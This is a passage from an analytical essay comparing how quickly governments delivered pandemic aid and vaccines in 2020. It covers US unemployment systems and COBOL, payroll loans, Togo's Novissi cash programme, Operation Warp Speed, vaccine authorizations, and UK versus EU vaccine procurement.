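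These averages show only when each state made its first payment. Many people waited much longer. In June, Wisconsin was still processing claims from March. The Boston study used bank transactions to follow low-income claimants whose benefits came late. Over about five weeks without payment, they cut their spending by 46 cents for each dollar of income they lost.

Old computers also influenced the law. Congressional staff would have liked to replace a set share of each worker's wages, but many state systems could not make that change quickly. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete 2026) attributes this account to Wendell Primus, an adviser to the Speaker of the House. Congress chose a flat $600 instead, and it decided quickly partly because it gave up on matching benefits to each worker's wages. The typical recipient ended up with more from benefits than from their old job.

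The third route ran through banks. The Paycheck Protection Program lent small firms about two and a half months of payroll costs and cancelled the debt if they spent most of the money on wages. It opened on 3 April, a week after the law passed. Its first $349 billion was gone by 16 April, and by August banks had made about 5.2 million loans worth $525 billion. The programme was new, but it extended an existing federal loan guarantee, and banks already had their customers' accounts and identity documents. Firms without a close relationship with a bank had trouble getting loans early on, much like people without a tax record who were trying to get payments.

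The economist David Autor and colleagues (2022) estimate that 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. They argue that the programme was poorly targeted because the US lacked the administrative systems to do better, while other rich countries used theirs to direct aid to firms in distress. So the US could use banks to pay millions of firms quickly, but it still had no current record of which firms were in trouble.

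| Programme | Machinery it used | Announced or signed (2020) | Days until it opened or first paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK furlough | Payroll returns | 20 March | 31 (opened) |
| UK self-employed grants | Annual tax returns | 26 March | 48 (opened) |
| US direct payments | Tax returns and bank details | 27 March | About 15 (first paid) |
| US $600 supplement | State benefit systems | 27 March | 25 (first paid, state average) |
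| US benefit for the self-employed | State benefit systems, few income records | 27 March | 38 (first paid, state average) |
| US payroll loans | Banks and a federal guarantee | 27 March | 7 (opened) |

### The COBOL study

State unemployment offices don't fit the preparation view well. They were set up to pay people who lost their jobs and had done so for decades, yet they were among the slowest to get money out. Their computer systems may have been too old. Every state once ran its benefits on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and 28 of the 50 still did in 2020.

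Michael Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, used this split as a natural experiment. He compared changes in the two groups of states before and after the national emergency declaration of 13 March 2020. In simplified form, his model for spending in state *i* on day *t* is

spending(*i*, *t*) = state(*i*) + day(*t*) + *β* × COBOL(*i*) × after(*t*) + controls.

The state term accounts for permanent differences between states, and the day term accounts for anything that affected the whole country on a given day. *β* is the extra change in COBOL states after the emergency began. The spending data cover about 10% of American credit and debit card purchases, measured against January 2020.

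COBOL states did have longer delays. The share of claims that took more than 70 days to pay rose 2.1 percentage points more in these states than in others, or about 4 points more with further controls. The true gap may be larger, because the official figures measure delays from when a claimant has filed, so they leave out hours spent on crashed websites and busy phone lines.

Card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states. The gap is 4.1 points in the simplest comparison, but COBOL states leaned Democratic and their residents were more cautious about the virus, so they might have stayed at home more anyway. Navarrete adjusts for this using the 2016 Republican vote share. With other controls, the estimate is between 2.4 and 2.8 points. He also found that federal direct payments, payroll loans and food aid per person did not differ significantly between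 the two groups of states.

He puts the cost to the economy at $40 billion or more between April and July alone. A Wisconsin contract worth up to $16.5 million suggests that modernizing all 28 systems would have cost less than $500 million. If his estimate is even roughly right, neglecting the systems cost far more than modernizing them would have.

The finding on spending is harder to believe than the finding on delays, though, because the effect looks suspiciously large. Another study that Navarrete cites found that the entire $600 supplement raised national spending by 2.7%. It is surprising that a moderate difference in delays should matter as much as the whole supplement, even though his figure includes knock-on effects that the other study leaves out. Vote share is also a crude measure of caution, so some of the gap may still reflect behaviour unrelated to benefits.

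Old software was also only a small part of the problem. Before the pandemic, fewer than 2.5% of claims took more than 70 days, both in states that used COBOL and in states with modern systems. In every month of the second half of 2020, more than 15% did in both groups. COBOL states had fewer long delays than the others in normal times, so good everyday performance was a poor guide to how a system would cope with new rules and many times its usual load at once.

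Wisconsin's unemployment insurance system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had been adding to for 50 years. A person had to handle each claim the software rejected. Rejections rose from 50,000–100,000 a year to more than 250,000, and the unit that handled them grew from 16 people to 140. HMRC, by contrast, had designed the furlough scheme so that few claims needed a human decision.

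### Old and new lending at the Federal Reserve

In March 2020 the Federal Reserve revived several lending programmes from the 2008 financial crisis. It announced on 17 March that it would again lend to the large securities firms it trades with, and was lending by 20 March. A programme to help money market funds meet withdrawals took five days to open, from 18 to 23 March, and had lent about $50 billion by early April. Staff could reuse the earlier programmes' legal structure and already dealt with the borrowers.

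The Main Street Lending Program was a new programme for medium-sized businesses, which were often too large for the payroll loans but too small to sell bonds. Banks would make the loans and sell 95% of each one to the Fed. The Fed promised the programme on 23 March, published terms on 9 April, revised them twice and was ready to buy loans on 6 July, 105 days after the promise. The programme could support up to $600 billion of lending, but it had supported about $17.5 billion, less than 3%, when it closed in January 2021.

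Two other programmes complicate what looks like strong support for the preparation view. The Fed also revived a 2008 scheme for loans backed by bundles of consumer and business debt, which took from 23 March to 17 June to start. Meanwhile, it announced a new programme on 6 April to finance banks that made Paycheck Protection loans, and opened it ten days later. The government guaranteed those loans in full, so the Fed did not have to judge the borrowers.

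The amount of judgement each loan required seems to explain the dates at least as well as whether the programme was new, which favours the task view. Main Street's low use also had causes besides its late start. Banks had to keep 5% of the risk, firms had to take on debt that would not be forgiven, and by July many firms could borrow elsewhere. The programme might have attracted few borrowers even if it had started earlier.

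### Cash programmes across countries

Britain and the US have unusually full tax records. *Drivers of Timely and Large-Scale Cash Responses to COVID-19* (Beazley, Marzi and Steller, 2021) examines whether existing systems mattered elsewhere by comparing government cash programmes in 53 low- and middle-income countries. It measures speed by the date of the first payment and looks for correlations with four groups of possible causes: the country's circumstances, its laws and funding, the capacity of its welfare system, and how it delivered services. It also uses case studies, because the date of the first payment can make a programme look faster than it was. Many recipients, often including most of the poorest, were paid later. The same measure would make the American direct payments look faster than they were, since the first went out in mid-April and the last many months later.

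*Cash Transfers in Pandemic Times* (Gentilini, 2022) used World Bank data and found that governments took 26 days on average to extend cash support to more people, with a range from 2 to 119. Raising payments to existing recipients took 18 days on average. Existing programmes that used social registries (lists of households that might qualify for aid) were faster.

This pattern supports the preparation view, but Gentilini concludes that existing delivery systems were not always necessary or sufficient. Most of the cash programmes were new. Welfare registries in poorer countries mainly list the very poor, but lockdowns also took income from street traders, drivers and other informal workers near the middle of the income distribution. Even a government with a good registry could be unable to find these workers.

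### Togo's Novissi

Togo is the hardest case for the preparation view. It is one of the world's poorer countries and had no social registry. Yet on 8 April 2020, about a week after declaring a state of emergency, it launched Novissi, a new cash programme that officials had built in about ten days.

An applicant dialled a short code on any mobile phone and entered the number on their voter card. The software looked up their home district and occupation in the national voter register. If they lived in an area under restrictions and had an informal job, the money arrived, often within minutes, in a mobile money account, which works on a basic phone and doesn't require a bank. Women received about $20 a month and men slightly less, in two instalments. The first phase reached more than half a million people.

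Novissi was new, but it depended on an existing voter register and existing mobile money networks. Togo had updated the register shortly before the presidential election of February 2020, and it held the occupation and home area of about 3.6 million adults. Private telephone companies ran the mobile money networks. Without the register, officials could not have decided who qualified, and without mobile money they would have had to hand out cash during a lockdown.

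White and Madgavkar (2021), writing for Project Syndicate, draw a similar lesson from 12 support programmes in seven countries, including Togo, the UK and the US. They conclude that large, fast and targeted payments require strong digital financial infrastructure. Twelve programmes are a small sample for such a strong claim, but Novissi is consistent with it.

Preparation can be defined so broadly that no case could count against the need for it, since every new programme uses something older, if only telephones and electricity. A stricter rule would count a system as preparation only if it was running before the crisis and did an essential part of the work. The voter register and mobile money both meet that rule. Novissi therefore contradicts the claim that a country needs an existing welfare system, but not the claim that it needs existing records and an existing way to pay people.

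Having voter registers and mobile money was not enough. Many African countries had both in 2020, but few combined them within ten days. In Togo, a small team at the digital economy ministry saw that an election database could serve as a welfare database, and the government let the team use it that way. This fits the authority view and the idea of *bricolage* from Ansell, Sørensen and Torfing.

The register was less useful for reaching the poorest people in rural Togo, because it had no data on income. Researchers instead trained a machine-learning model to estimate poverty from mobile phone records and satellite images, and a charity, GiveDirectly, funded payments that began in November 2020. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that this method missed 4% to 21% fewer of the people who should have qualified than the geographic methods the government had considered. They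 also estimated that it missed 9% to 35% more than methods using a full social registry, which Togo did not have.

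## How vaccines were designed, tested and authorized within a year

Vaccine developers, like the tax agencies, began 2020 with useful things in place. They also received billions of dollars and unusual freedom to act, so it is harder to tell what made them fast. A new vaccine usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and more than 65% of candidates fail, according to figures cited by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). But the UK authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine less than eleven months after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome.

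### A design borrowed from MERS

Coronaviruses enter human cells using the spike protein on their surface. The spike changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell, and many of the antibodies that block infection recognize only the earlier shape. A vaccine should therefore present the immune system with a spike that stays in that shape. Years before the pandemic, researchers found they could hold the spike in this shape by replacing two of its building blocks with proline, a rigid amino acid. The change worked on the spikes of the MERS virus, the original SARS virus and a coronavirus that causes colds.

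Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, describe how scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the company Moderna used this result. They had been studying MERS as a "prototype pathogen", a member of a virus family whose lessons should carry over to relatives that nobody has seen yet. They had also put the stabilized MERS spike into an mRNA vaccine, which protected mice from a lethal dose of MERS. They could therefore start on the new virus with a method that had already worked in animals:

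- **10 January 2020:** The genome became public. Within 24 hours the team had placed the two prolines at the matching positions in the new spike, working on a computer and without further experiments.
- **13 January:** Moderna and NIH settled the sequence of the vaccine itself, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.
- **By 15 January:** Production of vaccine for human trials began, alongside the first laboratory and animal tests.
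- **16 March:** The first volunteer received a dose, 66 days after the release of the genome.

Some earlier vaccines against measles and RSV, a common respiratory virus, had made later infections worse in children, so the team checked for this in mice. They gave some mice doses too small to protect them fully and found no sign that weak immunity made the disease worse. Two larger doses stopped the virus from multiplying in the lungs.

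Corbett and colleagues helped create the vaccine, so they have an interest in crediting their own earlier research, but the dates support their account. The American emergency vaccine programme did not exist until May, and years of MERS experiments could not have been completed in time even with unlimited funding from January.

### What a platform removes

A vaccine platform is a production technology that manufacturers can adapt to many diseases. In an mRNA vaccine, tiny fat particles carry genetic instructions into human cells, which then make the spike protein. To target a different virus, the manufacturer changes the instructions but keeps most of the chemistry, equipment and quality tests.

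Making an mRNA vaccine doesn't require growing the dangerous virus or developing a line of living cells that produces the right protein. Corbett and colleagues estimated that creating such cells and making a protein vaccine for trials takes more than a year, compared with a few weeks for mRNA.

Developers can also reuse safety evidence. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that all six companies in the American programme said experience with their platforms had helped. One already had more than ten animal toxicology studies of other vaccines on the same platform and did not think it needed a separate one for COVID-19. FDA guidance issued in June 2020 allowed companies to rely on such knowledge where the law and the science permitted.

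The mRNA platform was still a gamble because no regulator had ever licensed a vaccine that used it. Public money had helped develop it, including a grant of up to $24.6 million that the Pentagon's research agency awarded Moderna in 2013. The grant was small compared with what governments spent in 2020, but it came early enough to be useful.

### Which steps could overlap

Human trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in fewer than a hundred people, phase 2 looks at dose and immune response in up to several hundred, and phase 3 tests in thousands whether the vaccine prevents disease. Companies usually finish studying one phase before they start the next, partly because each costs more than the last and they don't want to pay for a large trial of a product that a smaller one would have ruled out. Much of the waiting therefore protects investors' money, and a government can remove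 the need for it by taking on the financial risk.

One company told GAO that it would normally spend about six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but in 2020 it took three weeks. All six companies that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before phase 1 was complete, and at least half had begun human trials before finishing some of their animal studies. All six still collected early safety and immune data from a small group before giving the vaccine to thousands of people.

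Moderna's timeline shows the overlaps.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | What ran alongside it | What limited its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10–13 January | – | Very little, given the earlier research |
| Making doses for the first trial | From mid-January | Animal studies | Production and quality checks |
| Phase 1 | From 16 March | Animal studies | Four weeks between doses, then time for an immune response |
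| Phase 2 | From 29 May | Phase 1 | The same |
| Phase 3 | From 27 July | Phases 1 and 2, large-scale production | Infections among volunteers, safety follow-up |
| Large-scale production | From the summer | Phase 3 | Factories, materials and trained staff |
| FDA review | 30 November–18 December | Production | Checking the data |

Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientist, said that his team had separated the steps it could accelerate from those it should not, as reported by Simunaci, in *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*. Phase 3 was the hardest to shorten, because researchers had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus in their ordinary lives. In a trial with two equal groups, the vaccine's efficacy is

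*E* = 1 − (cases in the vaccine group ÷ cases in the placebo group).

Moderna's final analysis had 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, so the vaccine's estimated efficacy was about 94%. If there had been only two or three cases in total, a similarly uneven split could easily have been due to chance.

The length of the wait depends on the epidemic. If *N* people join the trial and a fraction *r* of the placebo group falls ill each month, the time needed to collect *n* cases is roughly

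*T* = *n* / [*N* × *r* × (1 − *E*/2)] months.

A trial of 30,000 people might need 150 cases to test a vaccine with 95% efficacy. Reaching that number would take about two months if 0.5% of the placebo group fell ill each month, but more than nine months if only 0.1% did. The severe American outbreak that autumn therefore made the trials faster, and a country that had controlled the virus well would have been a poor place to run one.

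Paying for a larger trial can shorten the wait for natural infections, but not the four weeks between Moderna's two doses or the two months of safety follow-up that the FDA wanted. Together, those took a typical volunteer about three months. Deliberately infecting volunteers would have avoided the wait for natural infections, but the first such COVID-19 trial, in Britain, did not begin until 2021.

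### Operation Warp Speed

President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, two months after Moderna's first volunteer received a dose. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it with the Department of Defense. Slaoui, a former drug company executive, led the science. The operations chief, General Gustave Perna (2021), told senators that it brought together scientists, logisticians, doctors and experts from private industry. In an interview carried by 1619 Education, Slaoui said that before taking the job he asked whether anyone would interfere and whether the post was "empowered 100%". Bingham had asked for a similar mandate in Britain.

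The programme had committed more than $10 billion to vaccines by mid-October 2020, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2020). The total was at least $20 billion by March 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), and a Reuters report in Rappler later put it above $30 billion. About $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion committed by the end of 2020 went through "other transaction agreements", which let officials negotiate terms for each project.

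Much of this was at-risk funding, which means paying for development or production before knowing whether the product works. Each company's first large production award was for 100 million doses:

| Company | Platform | Award (2020) | When the US paid | US emergency authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion, July | On delivery, after authorization | 11 December 2020 |
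| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion, August | At production milestones | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Harmless virus that carries the spike gene | $1 billion, August | At production milestones | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion, July | At production milestones | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Harmless virus that carries the spike gene | $1.2 billion, October | At production milestones | None |
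| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion, July | At production milestones | None |

The contracts limited the government's losses. For example, the government could end Moderna's contract if the vaccine failed to win authorization, and Janssen's if the company abandoned its vaccine, though Janssen would still receive full payment for finished doses. Moderna's contract also offered a speed bonus of $3 per dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by 31 January 2021. The FDA authorized it six weeks before that deadline.

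The programme backed several vaccines because nobody knew which would work. If each of six candidates has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^6.

If each of the six candidates had the usual success rate of about 35%, the chance that at least one would succeed was 92%. With the 15% that Bingham remembers experts giving in May 2020, it was 62%. Both figures assume the candidates were independent, which they were not. They used three different platforms, which protected the programme if one technology failed, but all six targeted the spike protein, so they might all have failed together if the spike had been a poor target.

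Warp Speed is good evidence for the loss view, because officials accepted possible losses before they knew the outcome. GAO described the financial risk in a report of 17 November 2020, more than three weeks before the first US authorization. The benefit was that Americans received their first doses on 14 December, three days after the FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, because the company had already made and stored the doses.

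Early payment did not produce enough doses, though. Warp Speed aimed for 300 million, with the first available by January 2021. At the announcement in May 2020, Slaoui predicted a few hundred million by the end of the year, which was about ten times too high, according to BioCentury. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021.

Factories were short of space, staff and materials. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that suppliers used to ship within a week. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory construction, the State Department helped speed up visas for technicians, and officials used the Defense Production Act to give 18 supply contracts priority over other orders. These measures shortened some delays, but the US still competed with other countries for the same goods.

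### Did the money or the science matter more?

The six companies can be roughly compared because they all had large contracts with the same programme. Money was probably not the main cause of speed. Sanofi-GSK had one of the largest awards and a technology already in use for a flu vaccine, but its first version produced a weak immune response in older people, and it had not begun phase 3 by March 2021. Both mRNA vaccines were ready before the others. This order fits the claim that an adaptable platform saved time, though six companies are too few to rule out luck or differences in management.

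Pfizer's record also suggests that government money and authority do not fully explain how quickly the vaccines were developed. The company took no American development funding, and the government had no right to place staff in its factories, but the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine a week before Moderna's.

Public money still mattered to Pfizer, since the US had promised to buy 100 million doses at $19.50 each and its partner BioNTech received German government funding. But Pfizer also had enough cash to build up production before it knew the trial results. Moderna had never brought a product to market, and it relied on $430 million from HHS for trials and other development work, and on payments during production. At-risk funding probably mattered more to smaller companies than to large ones.

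Earlier science best explains why human trials could begin in March. Funding then let companies run trial phases together and make doses before they had results. It's not possible to say how much of the time saved came from each, because they depended on each other. Funders needed a promising design to support, and a small company might have waited months between trials without their money.

The effect of Warp Speed's authority is harder to isolate, because no comparable program ran under ordinary rules. Slaoui's mandate and the flexible contracts may well have saved weeks.

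### Three authorizations of one vaccine

Regulators in the UK and the US gave the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine an emergency authorization, which is temporary permission to use a product before full approval. The EU used a faster form of its normal licence. All three decisions relied on the same main trial, which had about 44,000 participants.

| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal route | Temporary authorization under Regulation 174 | Emergency use authorization | Conditional marketing authorization |
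| Review | Rolling, with advice from an independent expert commission | Request on 20 November, public advisory meeting on 10 December | Rolling from 6 October, formal application by 1 December |
| Required follow-up | Continued safety monitoring and checks on each batch | Median of at least two months after the last dose, before authorization | Two more years of trial results, after authorization |
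| Authorized | 2 December 2020 | 11 December 2020 | 21 December 2020 |
| First public vaccinations | 8 December | 14 December | 26–27 December |

In a rolling review, the regulator examines each set of data as the company produces it, instead of waiting for a complete application. The review overlaps with the trial, just as the trial phases overlapped with each other. By the time the final results arrived, British and European reviewers had already read much of the laboratory and manufacturing evidence.

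Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, recommended the vaccine on the advice of the Commission on Human Medicines, and a minister then authorized it, as counsel told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The UK was still following EU medicines law, which allowed any member state to permit temporary use in an emergency, so the UK did not need to leave the EU to authorize the vaccine this way. EU member states instead chose a joint decision that applied to all of them.

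American law allows emergency use if a product "may be effective" and its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA set a higher standard for COVID-19 vaccines, requiring companies to show safety and effectiveness in a "clear and compelling manner" in phase 3 trials with a median of two months' follow-up. A full US licence application typically includes at least six months of follow-up, but most side effects appear within about six weeks of vaccination. FDA staff also reanalysed the detailed trial data, and outside advisers discussed the vaccine in a public meeting.

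The European Medicines Agency recommended a conditional marketing authorization, which the European Commission granted the same day. This type of authorization lasts one year, can be renewed and requires the company to keep supplying data. The company also has more of a normal licence holder's responsibilities than it would under an emergency permit.

The three decisions came within 19 days of each other.

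### The Inquiry's causes and the later record

In April 2026, Hallett gave six reasons for the British success. Three were in place before the pandemic: earlier research, scientific networks and a strong system for clinical trials. The research included early mRNA work, much of it on cancer vaccines. The other three reasons were choices made in 2020. She did not rank them all or estimate how much time each saved.

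In a statement to Parliament on the same day, Prime Minister Starmer (2026) also credited the public health systems that delivered the vaccines to the whole population. Those systems help explain how quickly people got vaccinated, but not how quickly scientists developed the vaccines.

Hallett wants future plans to include quick research funding, support for many candidates before they are known to work, faster trial approvals and authorizations, and specialist taskforces. She also recommends a permanent panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations. She warns that the UK must not allow the capability it had in 2019 and 2020 to "wither."

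The partnership between the two American departments had dissolved by the end of 2021, and GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) warned that HHS had no strategy for replacing the specialized skills of defence staff. HHS later made some of its temporary posts permanent.

The US government has since cut its support for mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 HHS cancelled more than $700 million in support for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against bird flu. In August it announced it would wind down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, the agency that pays for emergency drugs and vaccines, and end 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. A few contracts in their final stages could continue.

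The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that other platforms would cope better with mutations. Protection against infection did fade as new variants spread, but Hallett found that the COVID-19 vaccines, including the mRNA ones, gave significant protection against serious illness and death. She cites an estimate that vaccination saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023.

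Other funders have replaced only part of the American money. In December 2025 CEPI, an international foundation that pays for epidemic vaccines, agreed to provide up to $54 million for the bird flu vaccine's final trial. The following month Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, told Bloomberg that because of opposition from US officials, the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials. If companies respond this way, the US could lose not only research projects but also experience in running trials, which money would not quickly restore in the next emergency.

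Britain can now make mRNA vaccines. Alexandra Jones, a senior science official, confirmed to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the country could not make them at all before the pandemic. In September 2025 Moderna opened a factory at Harwell in Oxfordshire, under a ten-year partnership with the government. It can make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. In ordinary years it is meant to supply the health service, which should keep the factory's staff practised and its equipment working. But it belongs to a single company, and because it relies on a single platform, it would be much less useful against a disease for which mRNA vaccines work badly.

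## The UK Vaccine Taskforce and the EU's joint purchase

Europe offers a better test of the authority view than Operation Warp Speed. The UK and the EU bought mostly the same vaccines from the same companies, but the UK used a small expert team and the EU used a board representing all 27 member states. By the end of March 2021, the UK had given roughly 50 doses for every 100 people and the EU fewer than 20. If the authority view is right, the British team's mandate should explain much of that gap.

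### A team, a panel and a business case

The British business secretary launched the Vaccine Taskforce on 17 April 2020, inside the business department. Its first officials knew little about the drug industry, so a board of outside experts advised them every two weeks. Catherine Bingham, who had spent 30 years investing in new medicines, sat on that board. On 6 May she set conditions for becoming chair, including a direct line to the prime minister, rapid decisions, a dedicated budget and a six-month term (Bingham, 2025, *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*).

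When she arrived, officials had already asked a management consultancy with no specialist knowledge of vaccines to survey the candidates. She gave the job to industry experts under her deputy, Clive Dix. A purchase then went through four steps:

1. Dix's team narrowed about 190 candidates to a shortlist, first dropping any that had no realistic chance of entering human trials in 2020.
2. The steering group, 11 people who met three mornings a week, chose the portfolio.
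3. The team outlined a deal with each company and negotiated the legal terms, while civil servants wrote the business case in parallel.
4. The department's most senior official approved the case, and the panel of four ministers made the final decision, often at short notice.

The Taskforce kept much of the usual paperwork. Its business cases often ran to more than 100 pages and followed a standard template, which had no section on science. The Taskforce saved time mainly by doing several jobs at once and by taking each deal to a single meeting.

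The Treasury also had to approve a £5.2 billion business case for the whole programme. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* dates this approval to July 2020. Bingham dates it to September and thinks it took too long, but she says the wait did not delay her team, which needed formal consent only for binding contracts.

The government also skipped an open selection process when it appointed her, and her husband was a Treasury minister at the time. Officials did examine her business interests, and her firm paused its investments in vaccine companies.

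### A mandate from 27 governments

The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not buy vaccines for member states at the start of 2020. A change in the law in April let it negotiate on their behalf, and it began approaching companies later that month without a strategy or a mandate from the member states. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands meanwhile formed their own buying group, the Inclusive Vaccine Alliance. On 13 June AstraZeneca announced a deal with the group for up to 400 million doses.

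The Commission published its vaccine strategy on 17 June. The next day, 62 days after the British Taskforce was launched, it set up a steering board with the member states and took over the Alliance's deal. The European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022), a report by the EU's external auditor, concludes that the EU started later than both the UK and the US.

Each member state had one seat on the steering board, which approved every contract. A joint team from seven states and the Commission negotiated with the companies. In practice the team split into small groups, each with representatives of two states, so a company did not face 27 negotiators at once.

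Each negotiation had three stages. The Commission first sent out questionnaires and met some of the companies. The negotiators then agreed a non-binding outline of price, volume, liability and delivery dates. Finally, the Commission invited the company to submit a formal tender, usually within about ten days. The auditors found that the tender added nothing to the major terms of the first nine contracts.

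A lack of expertise probably did more harm than the extra procedure. The Commission had not considered which skills its negotiators would need, whereas the British and American teams included supply-chain specialists. The European negotiators agreed the main terms without first examining how companies would make and ship their doses. About 40% of the marks in the tender were for production capacity, but a company's marks were only weakly related to how well it later delivered.

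The UK could have joined the EU scheme. Bingham objected that the country would have had no say in which vaccines to buy, would have had to give up its own deal with AstraZeneca, and could not have approached companies that the EU might want to deal with later.

### What each buyer signed

| Vaccine | UK deal | UK doses (millions) | EU contract | EU doses, without extra options (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
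| Oxford-AstraZeneca | 17 May 2020 (outline), 28 August 2020 (contract) | 100 | August 2020 | 300 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 20 July 2020 | 40 | November 2020 | 200 |
| Sanofi-GSK | 29 July 2020 | 60 | September 2020 | 300 (no duty to buy) |
| Janssen | 14 August 2020 | 30 | October 2020 | 200 |
| Novavax | 14 August 2020 | 60 | August 2021 | 100 |
| Valneva | 14 September 2020 | 60 | November 2021 | 24 |
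| Moderna | 16 November 2020 | 17 | December 2020 | 80 |
| CureVac | February 2021 (outline only) | 50 | November 2020 | 225 |

The table makes the UK look further ahead than it was, because the British dates mostly mark outline agreements, while the EU dates mark signed contracts. Bingham recalls that in July 2020 her team had signed no vaccine contracts and expected to sign none before the autumn. By the end of November, each side had signed five advance purchase agreements, which are contracts that pay a manufacturer early in return for doses if its vaccine succeeds. The outline agreements may still have given the UK an earlier place in companies' production plans.

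The UK committed more money and ordered more doses per person than the EU. Its original seven deals were for 367 million doses, about 5.5 per person. The contracts the EU signed in 2020 committed it to about 2.2 per person, excluding options. The UK's first five contracts included £914 million in down payments, nearly £14 per person. By the end of 2021 the EU had paid €2.55 billion, less than €6 per person. These figures support the loss view at least as well as the authority view.

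Both buyers protected the companies from the cost of claims over side effects. In all of the first five British contracts, the government promised to cover these costs. In the EU, an injured person could still sue the manufacturer under normal product liability law, but the member state would pay the compensation and legal costs. This protection did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent, deliberately done wrong or broken manufacturing rules. The companies wanted immunity from such lawsuits, as they had in the United States, but keeping the product liability law was the EU negotiators' only fixed condition.

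### The odds on seven vaccines

The Taskforce's business case put each vaccine's chance of being safe and effective at 5% to 10%. With seven independent candidates instead of Warp Speed's six, the same formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^7, gives a 30% chance of at least one success when *p* is 5% and a 52% chance when it is 10%. Bingham's team estimated that vaccines would be worth £10 billion to £200 billion to the economy if they ended the pandemic. If the government would spend the whole £5.2 billion whether or not a vaccine worked, then at a 52% chance of success the programme would break even if success was worth £10 billion, the lowest estimate. At a 30% chance, success would have to be worth about £17 billion.

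The business case is also evidence for the loss view, because the Taskforce's own figures gave a 48% to 70% chance that all seven vaccines would fail.

All seven vaccines won British approval, six by September 2022 and Sanofi-GSK's that December. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, the probability of six or more succeeding would have been about 6 in a million. Either the experts were far too pessimistic or the vaccines tended to succeed or fail together.

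There were good reasons to expect them to do so. Six of the seven targeted only the spike protein, as Warp Speed's candidates did, and the seventh, Valneva's, used the whole inactivated virus, including the spike. The companies also competed for the same materials and faced the same regulators.

A simple model illustrates how much this matters. Suppose there is a 12.5% chance that the virus is an easy target, in which case each vaccine has an 80% chance of working, and that otherwise none can work. Each vaccine still has a 10% chance overall (12.5% × 80%). But the chance of at least one success is now

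0.125 × (1 − 0.2^7) ≈ 12.5%,

far below 52%. Six or more successes, on the other hand, are no longer astonishing, with a probability of about 7%. The numbers are invented, but any risk that the candidates share reduces the value of adding more of them.

Some of the vaccines were also approved too late to help when people most needed them. Only Pfizer-BioNTech's, AstraZeneca's and Moderna's were in use in the UK by the spring of 2021. The buyers needed several vaccines to work, partly so that at least one would arrive early and in large quantities.

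### Why AstraZeneca supplied the UK first

The claim that the UK simply signed sooner is hardest to defend for AstraZeneca's vaccine. The British supply contract dates from 28 August 2020, while the UK government's own review dates the EU's deal to 14 August, two weeks earlier.

But the UK had a much older claim on the vaccine. The government had funded Oxford's vaccine technology since 2016 and its COVID-19 vaccine since March 2020, and had helped the university find a commercial partner. The partnership that Oxford and AstraZeneca announced on 30 April already provided for the British population to have access. The outline agreement of 17 May promised the UK 100 million doses, almost four weeks before AstraZeneca announced its deal with the four European countries.

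Bingham's term as chair began on 16 May, so her mandate cannot explain an agreement dated 17 May. Earlier research funding and a close relationship with Oxford are better explanations, and both support the preparation view.

Production in Britain also mattered. Bingham credits a group of British manufacturers and academics, who had begun working together in February 2020, with expanding it. The Taskforce then paid to install larger bioreactors, the tanks used to grow vaccine material, at Oxford Biomedica's existing factory. That site made the active ingredient for more than 76 million doses, and a plant in Wales put more than 87 million doses into vials. By November 2020 the Taskforce had committed £302 million to manufacturing. In February 2021, after its main contracts were in place, the EU set up its own team to help expand production.

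The contracts also differed on who would get doses first. Four of the UK's first five gave it some form of priority, although in one the priority covered only the initial order and in another only doses made in Britain. None included penalties for late delivery. The EU's eight advance purchase agreements contained no explicit promise of priority if world demand exceeded supply.

On 4 December 2020 AstraZeneca warned the Commission that it would miss its target for early 2021. In the first quarter it delivered 30 million of the 120 million doses in the contract. The contract provided no specific remedy, so the Commission sued in Belgium, first over late delivery and then for faster delivery and compensation.

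In June 2021 a Brussels court ruled that AstraZeneca had intentionally breached its contract with the EU. The company had given the UK priority by choosing not to supply the EU from factories at Oxford and at Halix in the Netherlands. The court ordered it to deliver 50 million doses by 27 September or pay €10 for each missing dose. The two sides reached a settlement on 3 September that set a new delivery schedule, and the Commission dropped its claims for compensation.

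The missing 90 million doses amounted to about 20 for every 100 people in the EU. Using them all at once would have closed more than half of the gap with the UK at the end of March, but some would have stayed in storage because several governments suspended the vaccine that month over rare blood clots. The UK had also authorized both the Pfizer-BioNTech and AstraZeneca vaccines earlier, which gave it a head start of a few weeks.

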